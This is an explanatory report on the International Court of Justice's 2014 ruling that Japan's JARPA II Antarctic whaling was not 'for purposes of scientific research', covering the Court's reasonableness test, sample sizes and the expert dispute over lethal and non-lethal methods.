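# The 2014 Whaling in the Antarctic Judgment and Its Test of Scientific Purpose

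## The whaling treaty, the moratorium and the research exemption

In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, Australia sued Japan before the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague that decides disputes between states. In most years Japan was killing hundreds of whales in the Southern Ocean under permits it had issued for scientific research. Both countries belonged to a treaty that set commercial catches at zero but exempted whaling "for purposes of scientific research". On 31 March 2014 the Court ruled that Japan's permits did not qualify for the exemption. The judges had to work out how an outsider can tell whether a programme really serves research. The same problem arises wherever a law restricts an activity but exempts researchers, as in recent proposals to limit the training of powerful AI models while still allowing safety research.

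### The treaty and its bodies

The whaling treaty is the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (the Whaling Convention), which followed two earlier treaties. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) traces the first, from 1931, to alarm about factory ships, which let crews process whales at sea and so opened up the waters around Antarctica. The 1931 treaty required whalers to carry licences and protected some kinds of whale, but it did not limit the total catch. Catches kept rising, the price of whale oil fell, and in 1937 governments also agreed to closed seasons and closed areas. They said openly that they wanted to preserve whale stocks to keep the whaling industry prosperous.

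The 1946 convention gives more weight to conservation, though not at the industry's expense. In the preamble, which the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) reproduces, the governments recognise that whalers had overfished one area and one species after another, and they declare an interest in safeguarding the stocks for future generations. They also expect to catch more whales as stocks grow. The last clause says that "proper conservation of whale stocks" will "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Governments that want whales left alone and governments that want to hunt them sustainably have both quoted this preamble, and both can do so without distorting it.

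Nearly all of the treaty's whaling rules are in the Schedule, a binding annex that covers catch limits, protected species, closed waters and similar matters. The International Whaling Commission (the Commission) can amend the Schedule by three quarters of the votes cast, with one vote for each member state. Amendments must be based on scientific findings and must take account of the interests of the whaling industry and of people who buy whale products. A government that objects within ninety days is not bound by the amendment unless it withdraws the objection. Governments used this right early. When the Commission kept the Antarctic limit at 14,500 "blue-whale units" (a measure that converts other species into blue whales), Norway, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Soviet Union all objected, and a treaty paper from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1959), records that the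 amendment bound none of them.

The Scientific Committee, which the Commission set up in 1950, provides scientific advice and consists mainly of scientists nominated by member governments. Since 1979, paragraph 30 of the Schedule has required governments to let the Committee review proposed research permits before issuing them. The Committee can criticise a permit but cannot block it, and when its members disagree, it generally does not adopt the majority view. Its reviews follow guidelines endorsed by the Commission. Annex Y applied in 2005, when Japan proposed the programme at issue, and Annex P has applied since 2008.

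### Article VIII

A short, separate article of the Convention covers research whaling. Regardless of anything else in the Convention, a member government may grant any of its own nationals a special permit "to kill, take and treat whales for purposes of scientific research". The government issuing the permit restricts the number of whales and sets other conditions as it "thinks fit". Whaling in accordance with the article is exempt from the operation of the Convention, including its catch limits and sanctuaries.

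A government that grants a research permit must report it to the Commission at once. At least once a year, it must also pass on the scientific information it has, including research results, so far as practicable. It must have the carcasses processed so far as practicable, and it decides what happens to the proceeds. Meat from whales killed for research can therefore be sold lawfully, as Australia, Japan and New Zealand all accepted in the case.

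The treaty does not define scientific research or limit how many whales may be killed for it, and no international body has to approve a permit. Most of the exemption's wording is older than the Convention. Article 10 of the 1937 agreement, in the copy hosted by Université Laval, is nearly identical and already has the words "thinks fit". This latitude probably seemed harmless, because nobody needed a research permit to get whale meat while commercial whaling was legal, and research catches stayed small. According to Australia's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2010) at the International Court of Justice, Japan killed 840 whales for research worldwide in the 31 years before commercial whaling stopped, or about 27 a year.

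### The moratorium and JARPA

In 1982 the Commission voted to set commercial catch limits for all whale stocks at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season on the high seas and the 1986 season on the coasts. This moratorium, in paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, was written as a temporary measure. The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018) still includes the original commitment that, by 1990 at the latest, the Commission would carry out a comprehensive assessment and consider setting other limits. The limits have stayed at zero, and *International Whaling Commission*, a page from the United States fisheries agency, NOAA Fisheries, describes the moratorium as still in place.

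Japan, like Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union, objected to the moratorium in time and could have continued commercial whaling, but it withdrew its objection in 1986. The Government of Japan's *Plan for the Second Phase of the Japanese Whale Research Program* (2005) dates the withdrawal to 1985, while the Schedule says it took effect in steps between May 1987 and April 1988. Australia told the International Court of Justice that Japan had acted under pressure, above all the prospect of American trade sanctions. The Court recorded the assertion without ruling on it. Japan's last commercial season in the Antarctic was 1986/87. Its ships returned in 1987/88 with special permits for the Japanese Whale Research Program under Special Permit in the Antarctic, or JARPA.

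Two further provisions of the Schedule apply in those waters. Paragraph 10(d) forbids factory ships and their catcher boats to take whales other than minke whales. Paragraph 7(b), which the Commission adopted in 1994, makes the Southern Ocean a sanctuary from commercial whaling. Japan objected to the sanctuary as it applied to Antarctic minke whales and did not withdraw the objection. Both provisions and the moratorium therefore protected fin whales in the Southern Ocean from Japanese commercial whaling, but only the moratorium protected minke whales there.

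JARPA took far fewer whales than the commercial hunt had. The International Whaling Commission's *Total Catches* lists Japan as taking 1,941 Antarctic minke whales in each of its last two commercial seasons and 273 in the first research season. Japan had originally proposed taking 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. It dropped the sperm whales and cut the minke sample to 300, explaining that a longer programme could get accurate results from smaller samples. From 1995/96 the sample was 400, plus or minus 10 per cent. Over its 18 seasons JARPA killed more than 6,700 minke whales; the Commission's table adds up to 6,816, including whales that crews killed but lost. JARPA's average yearly catch was still roughly fourteen times that of Japan's earlier research whaling.

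Australia called the programme a guise for commercial whaling. It cited a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the government's goal was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another", and a study group that in 1984 recommended scientific whaling as a way to stay in the Southern Ocean. Japan replied that Australia had taken the remarks out of context. It argued that the reason for the moratorium was that data on whale stocks were too poor to manage whaling properly, so it made sense to start collecting better data as soon as possible. The quotations are weak evidence of a guise, because Japan never hid that it wanted to resume commercial whaling, and a country can do honest research for that purpose. The Government of Japan describes JARPA as a way to resolve the scientific uncertainties and prepare for the return of sustainable whaling.

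JARPA's main task was to estimate biological quantities for Antarctic minke whales, particularly natural mortality (the chance that a whale dies of natural causes in a given year), which was an input to the Commission's method of setting catch limits at the time. In 1994, midway through the programme, the Commission agreed on a different method, the Revised Management Procedure, which it has never put into use. This method relies mainly on estimates of how many whales there are and how they divide into separate stocks, and depends far less on natural mortality. Japan added stock structure and environmental change to JARPA's objectives in 1995/96. In 1997 the Scientific Committee found that the Revised Management Procedure did not require JARPA's results, but that they might improve the management of minke whales, perhaps even allowing a larger catch at no greater risk. Australia and Japan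 still disagreed about JARPA's scientific value in 2013, but the Court did not decide the question because only the successor programme was before it.

### JARPA II as planned

Japan sent the Scientific Committee its plan for a second programme, JARPA II, in March 2005 and launched it that November. As before, the permits went to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation that dates from 1987, has received government subsidies and works under government supervision. The plan has four objectives:

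1. Monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem, including whale numbers, pregnancy rates, age at maturity, food supply and pollutants.
2. Modelling competition among whale species, and developing new management objectives from the model.
3. Tracing how whale stocks, and the boundaries between them, change over time and from place to place.
4. Improving the procedure for managing Antarctic minke whales.

Much of the discussion of competition comes from the krill surplus hypothesis, under which the overhunting of fin, humpback and other large whales left a surplus of krill, the small crustaceans they eat, and this allowed minke whales to multiply. Fin and humpback whales have since begun to recover, so the species now compete for krill and minke numbers may fall.

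Japan's planners complained that the Revised Management Procedure would treat a fall of that kind as the result of overhunting and cut the minke quota, possibly to zero, even though hunting was not the cause. They also listed goals that a future multi-species policy might adopt, such as speeding up the recovery of blue and fin whales and favouring species "with high economic value". It is unclear how important the hypothesis was to the programme. In the plan, Japan undertook to test it along with several others, but it told the Court that JARPA II did not claim to verify the hypothesis, only to explore it as one idea among several while building a model of the ecosystem. Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist whom Australia called as an expert, thought it was the only clearly identifiable hypothesis in the programme.

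The new plan roughly doubled the number of minke whales to be caught each year and added two species. Japan's scientists set the figures by calculating how many whales they would need to detect trends.

| Target sample size per season | JARPA, early seasons | JARPA from 1995/96 | JARPA II, two trial seasons | JARPA II from 2007/08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whales (plus or minus 10 per cent) | 300 | 400 | 850 | 850 |
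| Fin whales | none | none | up to 10 | 50 |
| Humpback whales | none | none | none | 50 |

With the allowance, the minke catch could reach 935. The fin whales would add substantially to the weight of the catch, since an adult weighs 60 to 80 tons and a minke 8 to 10. Fifty fin whales weigh about as much as 400 minke whales.

Ships were to follow lines that scientists had drawn in advance, some through areas with few whales. Crews would take a lone whale of a target species if they met it within three nautical miles of the line, and two animals at random from a school. Japan contrasted this with commercial whaling, in which crews seek valuable species and larger animals. The plan also included sighting surveys, skin and blubber samples from living whales, and satellite tags. It had no end date, but Japan divided the work into six-year phases with a review after each, arguing that monitoring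 an ecosystem requires a continuing programme.

### How the case reached the Court

By then the International Whaling Commission had been objecting to research whaling for years. In one resolution it counted more than thirty earlier resolutions on the subject since the moratorium, and recalled its 2003 request that nobody consider a new JARPA programme until the Scientific Committee had reviewed the old one in depth. Japan held its own review meeting in January 2005, but the Committee's final review came in December 2006, a year after JARPA II had begun. The Commission urged Japan in 2005 to withdraw the JARPA II plan or do the work without killing whales, and in 2007 to suspend the killing indefinitely. Such resolutions are recommendations, and Japan did not follow them.

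In December 2007 Australia, 29 other countries and the European Commission sent Japan a joint objection. Japan made one concession in response. Aware of the particular concern about humpback whales, it postponed hunting them for as long as efforts to "normalise" the International Whaling Commission went forward. Those efforts produced a compromise text in April 2010 that would have stopped research whaling for ten years, but the negotiating group had not agreed on it. On 31 May 2010, shortly before the Commission was due to consider the text, Australia filed its case. Global Issues reported in *Australia Stands Firm on Anti-Whaling Move vs. Japan* (2010) that two of Australia's allies, New Zealand and the United States, preferred diplomacy.

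In November 2012 New Zealand applied to intervene as a non-party, a right that the Court's Statute gives to any state that belongs to a treaty the Court is interpreting. It argued largely on Australia's side. Japan contended that the Court could not hear the case, because Australia had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with an exception for disputes about exploiting sea areas whose boundaries are still unsettled. The Court rejected the objection because Australia and Japan had no overlapping maritime claims that would require a boundary.

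The dispute had narrowed by the hearings of June and July 2013. Australia's application had also invoked treaties on biological diversity and on trade in endangered species, and had warned that JARPA II might deplete small whale stocks. Australia's specific complaints in its final submissions all fell under the Whaling Convention, and it did not argue that the planned catches would harm the stocks. It accused Japan of breaching the moratorium, the factory-ship ban and, for fin whales, the sanctuary, and of neglecting the review procedure in paragraph 30. Japan denied neglecting the procedure. It answered the other accusations by invoking Article VIII, arguing that JARPA II was whaling for purposes of scientific research and that the other rules Australia cited therefore did not apply.

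## The two questions the Court asked

Japan's defence rested on five words in Article VIII, "for purposes of scientific research". Before applying those words, the judges had to decide what they mean and how far to trust Japan's own application of them. Lawyers call the second question the standard of review, which is how closely, and by what criteria, a court examines a decision that another body has made. Almost any government with a research plan would win under a very trusting standard, while a standard with no trust at all would require sixteen judges to settle arguments that divide whale biologists.

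### Who decides what counts as research

Japan first argued that Article VIII was "free-standing" and that research whaling lay entirely outside the Whaling Convention. It later accepted that the article has to fit with the rest of the treaty, though still as an exemption from it. Australia called the article a limited exception and wanted the judges to read it narrowly, because it lets governments kill animals that the treaty aims to conserve. The article opens with "Notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention", and a later clause exempts whaling under the article from the Convention's operation. New Zealand argued that the later clause would be unnecessary if the opening words had already taken research whaling out of the treaty.

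The International Court of Justice took a position between the two sides. Article VIII is part of the Convention and must be read in light of the whole, but whaling that meets its conditions is exempt from the other rules. Since the preamble supports both conservation and hunting, the judges saw no reason to read the article either narrowly or broadly. Research under the article need not serve either of those aims. Annex P, the Scientific Committee's guidelines for reviewing permits, allows projects that test hypotheses not directly related to managing marine life.

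The Court also had to interpret the words "thinks fit". Japan argued that the government issuing a permit is best placed to judge the science and has a "margin of appreciation", within which an international court accepts the state's own assessment. The Court held that a government has discretion to refuse a permit or attach conditions to it, but that whether the whaling is for purposes of research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The grammar of the article supports this, because "thinks fit" applies to the restrictions and conditions, not to the purpose. The reading is harder to reconcile with what came later, because much of the judgment is about numbers, and the number of whales is one of the restrictions a government sets as it thinks fit. Presumably a government may choose the number only if the whaling is for research to begin with.

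### A standard borrowed from a dispute about beef

Australia and New Zealand wanted the Court to decide for itself whether Japan had complied with the treaty. They argued that if judges checked only for good faith, with a strong presumption in favour of the state, each government could in effect write its own exemption and the collective management of whales would fail. They pointed to things an outsider can examine, such as a programme's design, methods and results.

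For most of the case, Japan argued for a much lighter standard of review. It said the judges could ask only whether its decision was "arbitrary or capricious", "manifestly unreasonable" or made in bad faith. On this view, they could protect the integrity of the process behind the decision but could not review the decision itself.

Japan changed its position on 15 July 2013, the day before the hearings ended. According to the International Court of Justice's record of that afternoon, Vaughan Lowe, an Oxford professor emeritus arguing for Japan, told the judges that Japan agreed with Australia and New Zealand that the test was whether a state's decision was "objectively reasonable", or "supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" and in that sense "objectively justifiable". The second formulation was a quotation that Japan had already used in a footnote on page 412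 of its written defence, and Lowe now made it central to the argument.

The quotation comes from the WTO's *United States* (2008), a ruling by the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization on Europe's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. Trade rules required Europe to base a permanent ban of this kind on a scientific assessment of the risk. The panel that first heard the dispute had consulted six scientists, compared their opinions, and sided with the majority or with whichever experts seemed to have the best arguments. The Appellate Body held that this was the wrong exercise. A panel should not decide whether a risk assessment is correct. It should take these steps instead:

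1. Identify the science on which the government relied.
2. Check that it comes from a qualified and respected source and is rigorous enough to count as reputable. A minority view will do.
3. Check that the government's reasoning from that science is objective and coherent.
4. Ask whether the results of the assessment sufficiently warrant the ban.

A panel may consult experts at each step, but not to find out whether those experts would have reached the same conclusion as the government.

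This favoured Japan, because if a respectable minority view was enough, it did not have to win the argument among the scientists. Its expert, Lars Walløe, then president of the learned society Academia Europaea, had testified that JARPA II was definitely a scientific research programme. Lowe said the real question in the case was what to do when scientists disagree, and he proposed that the judges ask only whether a state could reasonably regard the programme as scientific research. He told them they could no more draw a line between science and non-science than decide what is "Art". In his view, disagreements about sample sizes or the need to kill whales were arguments within science and had no bearing on whether JARPA II was science.

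But the formula was stricter than Lowe's use of it suggested. The WTO ruling placed it between deciding everything afresh and deferring totally, and cited the Appellate Body's earlier refusal to apply a "deferential 'reasonableness' standard" to food-safety science.

*The ICJ Whaling Case*, a 2017 law journal article, describes the Court's test as an extract from this trade case law. The judges may well have got the idea there, but they cited no precedent when they announced their standard. Their standard also compares a whaling programme with the programme's own aims, whereas a trade panel compares a government's measure with the evidence behind it.

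### The two questions

The Court set out its standard in one paragraph of the judgment. It would first ask whether the programme involves scientific research, and then whether the killing is "for purposes of" that research. To answer the second question, which this report calls the objective-design test, the Court would examine whether the programme's design and implementation, "in the use of lethal methods", are "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives".

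A programme has to pass on both counts because the judges treated "scientific research" and "for purposes of" as separate requirements, as Australia had. Japan had not contested that approach, and this hurt its case. Lowe's question was whether a reasonable government could call the programme science. JARPA II would very probably have passed that test, since the Court itself accepted that the programme's activities could "broadly be characterized as 'scientific research'". The Court instead asked whether there was a reasonable link between what a programme does to whales and what its sponsors want to find out. Under that test, sample sizes are evidence for the Court to consider, not just a matter for scientists.

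The phrase "in the use of lethal methods" focuses the test on the killing. Counting whales from a ship needs no permit, so even an excellent sighting survey does little to justify killing whales in the same programme. "Design and implementation" means that the judges look at both the plan and what the ships did afterwards. Because the objectives are the "stated" ones, the Court works from them as written. It said it did not need to judge their scientific merit or importance, and that it would not try to settle disagreements over scientific or whaling policy.

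The government that issued the permit has to explain its decision. The Court reasoned that a state that grants a permit has already determined that the killing is for research, so the judges will look to that state for the objective basis of its decision. Lowe had resisted something like this, complaining that Australia had brought the case and so had to spell out what the law required. The Court did not say that it was reversing the burden of proof, but the practical effect is similar, because a gap in the government's explanation counts against the government. Japan eventually lost because the Court found that the evidence did "not establish" that JARPA II's design and implementation were reasonable, and nobody had to prove that they were unreasonable.

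In *Whaling in the Antarctic (Decl. Keith)*, Keith (2014), a judge in the majority, generally agreed with the test but preferred to ask whether the decision to award a permit was "objectively justifiable", meaning that coherent scientific reasoning supported it. This is closer to the trade-law wording. It also applies to the decision rather than the programme, so it seems less suited to judging what happened at sea in later seasons. Yusuf (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, objected to any test of reasonableness as "extraneous" to the treaty.

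### Why the Court did not define science

Australia had offered the judges a definition. Relying mainly on Marc Mangel, it argued that research under the Convention has four essential characteristics:

- defined and achievable objectives, in the form of questions or hypotheses, that aim to add to knowledge important for conserving and managing whale stocks;
- appropriate methods, which include killing only where researchers cannot meet the objectives in any other way;
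- peer review;
- no adverse effect on the stocks.

Japan offered no definition of its own and argued that none could be authoritative. Alan Boyle, another of its lawyers, read out a description of science that 72 Nobel laureates and other scientists had given the United States Supreme Court in a case about teaching creationism. It describes collecting data systematically and inferring the principles behind them, and only partly resembles Mangel's list. Boyle also pointed out that fisheries and pollution treaties depend on long-term monitoring, so if monitoring is not science, governments have been making decisions under those treaties without a scientific basis.

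Lowe gave the best example. Researchers might say they are testing the hypothesis that whales' blubber is thinning because of changes in the krill supply, or that they want to see what is happening to the blubber. The work could be the same, and it would be strange if the first wording made it lawful and the second made it a breach of a treaty. Mangel had already softened his position under cross-examination, accepting that research need only address an identified set of questions developed within a conceptual framework.

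Lowe was less successful in keeping the other side's idea out of his answers. Hilary Charlesworth, whom Australia had chosen as a judge for the case, asked whether Japan saw any objective elements in the phrase. Lowe said it did, and that the whaling has to be designed to collect the samples and data "necessary" to yield knowledge about questions defined within a scientific framework. He said there was no magic in the formulation, but it ties the samples to the questions, much as the objective-design test does.

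The judges considered Australia's criteria one at a time. They noted that the experts on both sides wanted research to start from particular hypotheses but differed over how specific these had to be. They agreed that peer review is common practice, but that does not make it a requirement for research, and the Convention has its own system of review by the Scientific Committee. Everyone accepted that research must not harm the stocks, but this mattered little in the case because Australia did not claim that JARPA II's planned catches would do so. The judges had to examine the rule about killing only as a last resort more closely, because Australia based it partly on the Commission's resolutions.

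The Court thought Mangel's criteria largely reflected what one expert regarded as "well-conceived scientific research". Such criteria don't define "scientific research" as the treaty uses the term, because badly conceived research is still research. The judges rejected Mangel's list and declined to write their own.

So the only guide to the first question is how JARPA II passed it. The programme had areas of inquiry that matched its four objectives, scientific staff were to collect and analyse data systematically, and the objectives fell within categories that the Scientific Committee's guidelines recognise. A government with competent scientists should pass this test easily. *The ICJ Whaling Case* contends that the Court adopted a definition of science here while denying that it had one. Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, is more favourable, and credits the judges with separating their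 own role from the scientist's and respecting both.

### What the Commission's resolutions are worth

Australia's last-resort rule had some support in International Whaling Commission resolutions and guidelines. A 1986 resolution recommends that governments consider whether non-lethal techniques could practically and scientifically meet the research objectives. Under Annex P, applicants should explain why such techniques, or existing data, would be insufficient. A much stricter 1995 resolution recommends that governments permit killing only in exceptional circumstances, for critically important questions that neither existing data nor non-lethal techniques can answer.

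Because the resolutions are only recommendations, they could not bind Japan by themselves. Australia therefore relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for interpreting treaties. It requires interpreters to take account of any later agreement between the parties about what a treaty means, and of later practice that shows such an agreement. Australia argued that the resolutions were evidence of both.

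The International Court of Justice disagreed for two reasons. First, many of the resolutions, including the strong 1995 one, had passed without the support of every member, and in particular without Japan's, so they could not establish what all the parties had agreed. Second, although resolutions adopted by consensus or unanimously may help with interpretation, the texts that had consensus were too weak to support Australia's case. Under the 1986 resolution and Annex P, governments were only asked to take non-lethal methods into account, and were not forbidden to kill whales where another method existed.

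The resolutions still had some force, because members have a duty to co-operate with the Commission and the Scientific Committee. From this the Court derived a duty to give "due regard" to recommendations that call for an assessment of non-lethal alternatives. Lowe had conceded nearly as much on 15 July, when he accepted that acting in good faith includes having regard to the Commission's resolutions, and said that Japan had done so. A government may therefore reject a recommendation after considering it, but it takes a legal risk if it doesn't consider the recommendation or has no evidence afterwards that it did.

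### The seven elements

To judge whether a programme's design and implementation are reasonable, the Court listed the kinds of evidence it would consider:

1. decisions about the use of lethal methods;
2. the scale on which the programme uses them;
3. the method for choosing sample sizes;
4. how the target sample sizes compare with the actual take;
5. the programme's time frame;
6. its scientific output;
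7. how far it co-ordinates its work with related research projects.

The Court drew these elements from the arguments that Australia and Japan had made about JARPA II. It said only that the relevant elements "may include" them, so the list is open. It gave the elements no weights and did not say how many failings would disqualify a programme.

The items also differ in kind. The first three concern whether the killing fits the research questions, which is the subject of the test. Output and co-ordination are more like indirect evidence. A well-designed study can produce little because of bad weather or bad luck, and a team may work alone because other scientists refuse to work with it. Poor results might lead a judge to examine the design more closely, but it is hard to see how they could be enough on their own to fail a programme. The comparison of targets with catches probably falls between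 these two groups. Missing a target once proves little, but if a team misses it year after year and never revises the plan, there is reason to ask whether it needed that number in the first place.

### Money and motive

Neither side disputed the right to sell the meat, but Australia argued that a large volume of meat, and a trade in it, can cast doubt on the reason for killing the whales. Japan replied that selling the catch is a common way to pay for fisheries research.

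The Court found that selling whale meat and spending the proceeds on research is not enough, on its own, to put a permit outside Article VIII. But a government may not fund its research by killing more whales than would otherwise be reasonable for the programme's stated objectives.

Motive was harder, because Japan openly wanted commercial whaling to resume. Australia argued that aims such as preserving jobs or keeping a whaling fleet in being would show that the killing was not for research. Japan answered that the moratorium itself provides for review on "the best scientific advice", so a country that wants the ban lifted is entitled to go and gather the science. One of the judges, Giorgio Gaja, asked how the Court should treat mixed motives, and Lowe replied at some length:

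- International courts usually look at what a state did and leave its reasons alone. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about warships passing through a strait, the judges had concerned themselves with the manner of the passage and not with its purpose.
- A state that expropriates property must do so for a public purpose. Japan's lawyers had found no tribunal that, having established such a purpose, went on to check for other motives alongside it.
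- Where the whaling rules demand a single purpose, they contain the word "solely", as in the Schedule's provisions on ships used solely for freezing or salting meat. Article VIII does not have it.

New Zealand had relied on a 2009 judgment in which the Court said that a right granted for an express purpose in principle excludes other purposes. Lowe read this more modestly, to mean that a right given for one purpose does not cover acts done for another. That reading leaves open what happens when a state acts for the first purpose and would also like to achieve the second.

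The judges mostly sided with Japan on motives beyond science, such as money and politics. They said such motives do not disqualify a programme, because states often pursue several goals with one policy and an objective test does not depend on the intentions of individual officials. More importantly, they added that these motives cannot justify killing more whales than the research reasonably requires. The research objectives "alone must be sufficient to justify the programme".

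This also meant that the Court did not have to decide whether Japan had acted in bad faith. Australia's counsel James Crawford had warned against basing judicial review mainly on such "subjective" notions, although a colleague later accused Japan of bad faith. The judges also did not have to decide whether JARPA II was commercial whaling in disguise, because they held that the three rules Australia invoked cover all whaling that is neither research under Article VIII nor aboriginal subsistence hunting. A programme that fails the test therefore breaches whichever of those rules apply to it, whether or not it is commercial. As Payne observes, an inquiry into commercial character might have led the judges to examine meat sales, employment and the return on capital.

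### An invented case

Suppose a country bans felling in an ancient forest except "for purposes of scientific research". A forestry institute obtains a permit to find out how much a long drought slowed the growth of the oaks. It needs a slice of each trunk to measure the rings. The slowdown varies from tree to tree with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the institute's plan is to estimate the average to within 5 points, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The textbook formula gives the number of trees:

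(1.96 × 20 ÷ 5)² ≈ 62

The institute sets its target at 620. That would narrow the margin of error to about 1.6 points, but the plan gives no reason for wanting such precision. The institute sells the timber and pays its staff with the proceeds.

This is scientific research, because trained people systematically collect and analyse data to answer a real question. But it fails the objective-design test because the stated objective does not require the other 558 trees. The institute included them because it needs to pay salaries, and under the Court's rule on funding that need cannot justify them. If the institute had written a margin of 1.6 points into its objectives, the same formula would have produced roughly 620 trees, and a court that declines to judge the importance of objectives would have had much less reason to object.

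The Court's test is more lenient than a test of best method. Suppose the institute had asked for 80 trees to allow for rotten trunks, when a cleverer statistician could have managed with 55. A test of best method would reject the plan, but the Court's would very likely accept it, because the judges said it was not for them to decide whether a design is the best possible means to its ends. Payne's summary that the Court found a lack of "scientific merit" in Japan's programme is therefore a little misleading, though Payne rightly narrows it at once to the unjustified scale of the killing.

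If the institute fells the 62 trees its research question requires, but its director privately hopes to keep the local sawmill in business, it would fail a test of motive and pass the Court's test. A sincere director who felled 620 trees because big samples are satisfying would pass a test of motive but fail the Court's, because that number does not follow from the research question.

Australia and New Zealand wanted a test of strict necessity, which would forbid killing if there were any other way to meet the objective. If researchers could read the rings from thin cores drilled out of living oaks, a little less reliably and at greater cost, the strict test would bar the institute from felling any trees. Under the Court's reading, it might still fell its 62 oaks, provided it had considered coring and could reasonably explain why it chose felling. If it had never considered coring, that would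 count against it, even if felling turned out to be the better method.

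## Whether the whales had to be killed

The Court first examined Japan's decision to kill whales at all. Japan said lethal methods were "indispensable" to JARPA II's first two objectives, monitoring the ecosystem and modelling competition among species, because the data had to come from internal organs and stomachs. Australia accused Japan of an "unbending commitment to lethal take" and argued that researchers could learn more from living whales. Australia's experts were Marc Mangel and Nick Gales, the chief scientist of its Antarctic programme. Japan's was Lars Walløe, who had directed Norway's research on marine mammals since 1986. All three accepted that lethal methods can have a place in whale research, but they disagreed about when those methods are justified.

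### Data from dead and living whales

Much of the argument was about how to determine a whale's age. Wax builds up in layers in a whale's ear canal, and researchers can estimate the whale's age by cutting the plug open and counting the layers. They use other samples and techniques to study different questions.

| Source of data | What it can show | State of the whale |
|---|---|---|
| Ear plugs | Age, and age at sexual maturity | Dead |
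| Ovaries | Reproductive history | Dead |
| Stomach contents | What the whale has eaten recently, and how much | Dead |
| Blubber thickness, as JARPA II measured it | How well the whale has been feeding | Dead |
| Biopsy of skin and blubber | Stock, individual identity, some pollutants | Alive |
| Satellite tags and dive recorders | Migration, diving and feeding behaviour | Alive |
| Photographs | Individual identity, body length | Alive |
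| Sighting surveys | Numbers and distribution | Alive |

Australia and Japan agreed that nobody can examine a whale's organs or stomach contents without killing it. Mangel also conceded that there was no effective way to tell the age of a living whale, and Walløe (2013), in *Scientific review of issues raised by the Memorial of Australia*, quoted this concession. (Japan later tried estimating age from DNA in skin samples, under NEWREP-A.) But Mangel (2011), in *An Assessment of Japanese Whale Research Programs Under Special Permit*, maintained that non-lethal methods could supply nearly all the same information. Walløe partly agreed. He acknowledged that researchers already counted whales without killing them and that biopsies could in theory reveal how minke whales divide into stocks, but he doubted that a ship could collect enough biopsies.

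### Biopsies and tags

To take a biopsy, a researcher fires a hollow dart that cuts out a little skin and blubber and then drops off. Walløe put the maximum range of the Japanese system at 18 metres, while a harpooner could fire from as far as 60. A large ship cannot easily get within 18 metres of a minke whale, and the Southern Ocean is often too rough for small boats, so he expected far fewer biopsies than carcasses for the same effort.

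Gales (2013), in *Statement by Dr Nick Gales in Response to the Expert Statement*, responded by citing two trials from international survey voyages, for which Japan had provided the ships. In the first, crews made successful shots at minke whales from distances of 15 to 40 metres and needed an average of 24 minutes per sample. When a minke whale was killed, chasing it, handling it and towing it to the factory ship took 59 minutes, according to a 1979 paper.

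Gales's figure looks generous, because he counted 12 samples, while the voyage report extract attached to his statement records only nine from 18 approaches. The approaches averaged 20 minutes each, or nearly 40 minutes per sample. The crews had also picked out groups of whales, because lone minke whales are hard to approach. In the second trial they met only lone whales and still took four samples in under two hours. The trials were tiny, but even at 40 minutes, taking a biopsy was quicker than obtaining a carcass, so Walløe's claim that only killing could supply enough genetic samples seems weak. Gales also cited a 1991 report by Japanese researchers, who had sampled four minke whales without substantial problems while testing their own biopsy system.

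Walløe had a stronger case on satellite tags. Researchers had tagged many large whales successfully, but they rarely managed to tag minke whales, and the few tags that worked soon failed, probably because of drag on a fast swimmer. He could even quote Gales, who had written in 2010 that tagging the species would probably take "a significant investment of effort". Gales's main statement, *Statement by Dr Nick Gales* (2013), reported that American and Australian teams had since tagged and biopsied Antarctic minke whales, in the 2012/13 season, and recorded their dives and feeding. That was about eight years after Japan wrote the JARPA II plan, which included some satellite tagging, so it is weak evidence of how practical tags were for minke whales in 2005. But it suggests that Japan should have looked at the question again while the programme was running.

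There was less room to dispute the use of non-lethal methods on the larger species. Japan accepted that researchers had used biopsies and tags on some of them, and a fin whale biopsy took about 34 minutes on the survey voyages. Yet JARPA II added fin and humpback whales to the species that Japan planned to kill.

### What the carcasses were worth

Australia's experts also argued that much of the data from dead whales was of little use. Walløe defended the use of ear plugs to estimate whales' ages. He said that ages show how many whales survive from each year's births, whereas a sighting survey gives only a total, and that an outside scientist who read JARPA ear plugs blind had found the Japanese readings generally reliable. Gales replied that misreading was only one of the problems. JARPA had collected ear plugs from nearly 7,000 whales without establishing the natural mortality rate, and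 models of how the population had changed also relied on ages from the commercial era, when whalers targeted larger animals.

It was difficult to estimate a whale's daily food intake from the contents of its stomach, which showed only one meal. Crews killed whales only by day, so researchers had to assume how much the animals ate at night and how fast they digested it. Gales argued that the result was no more precise than an estimate from body size, which doesn't require killing the whale. Walløe called the body-size method at best "a hopeful guess". Faeces were the other non-lethal source, but he thought they were impossible to collect from minke whales in those waters, and they would show only what a whale had eaten, not how much. In 2007 the Scientific Committee had agreed that it would be hard to get beyond broad estimates until researchers knew more about digestion and night feeding.

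Walløe cited thinning blubber as a sign that the ecosystem had changed. He based this on a paper he had co-written, which estimated that blubber thinned by about 0.2 millimetres a year over the JARPA period. Gales pointed out that the Scientific Committee had since criticised the paper's statistics and concluded that the trend might not be real.

Walløe and Gales disagreed about whether whales had to be killed to measure the pregnancy rate, which JARPA II set out to monitor. Walløe listed changes in the rate among the things that could be learned only by killing females. Gales said that a biopsy is enough to tell whether a whale is pregnant.

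Gales's more basic complaint was that Walløe kept asking whether a measurement required a dead whale before asking whether anybody needed the measurement. He said nobody had made the scientific case for measuring pollutants in minke whales, so there was no reason to take samples for that purpose by any method. This objection would matter to a funding committee, but it was less useful in court because the judges had decided not to assess the merit or importance of Japan's objectives.

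### Killing was not unreasonable in itself

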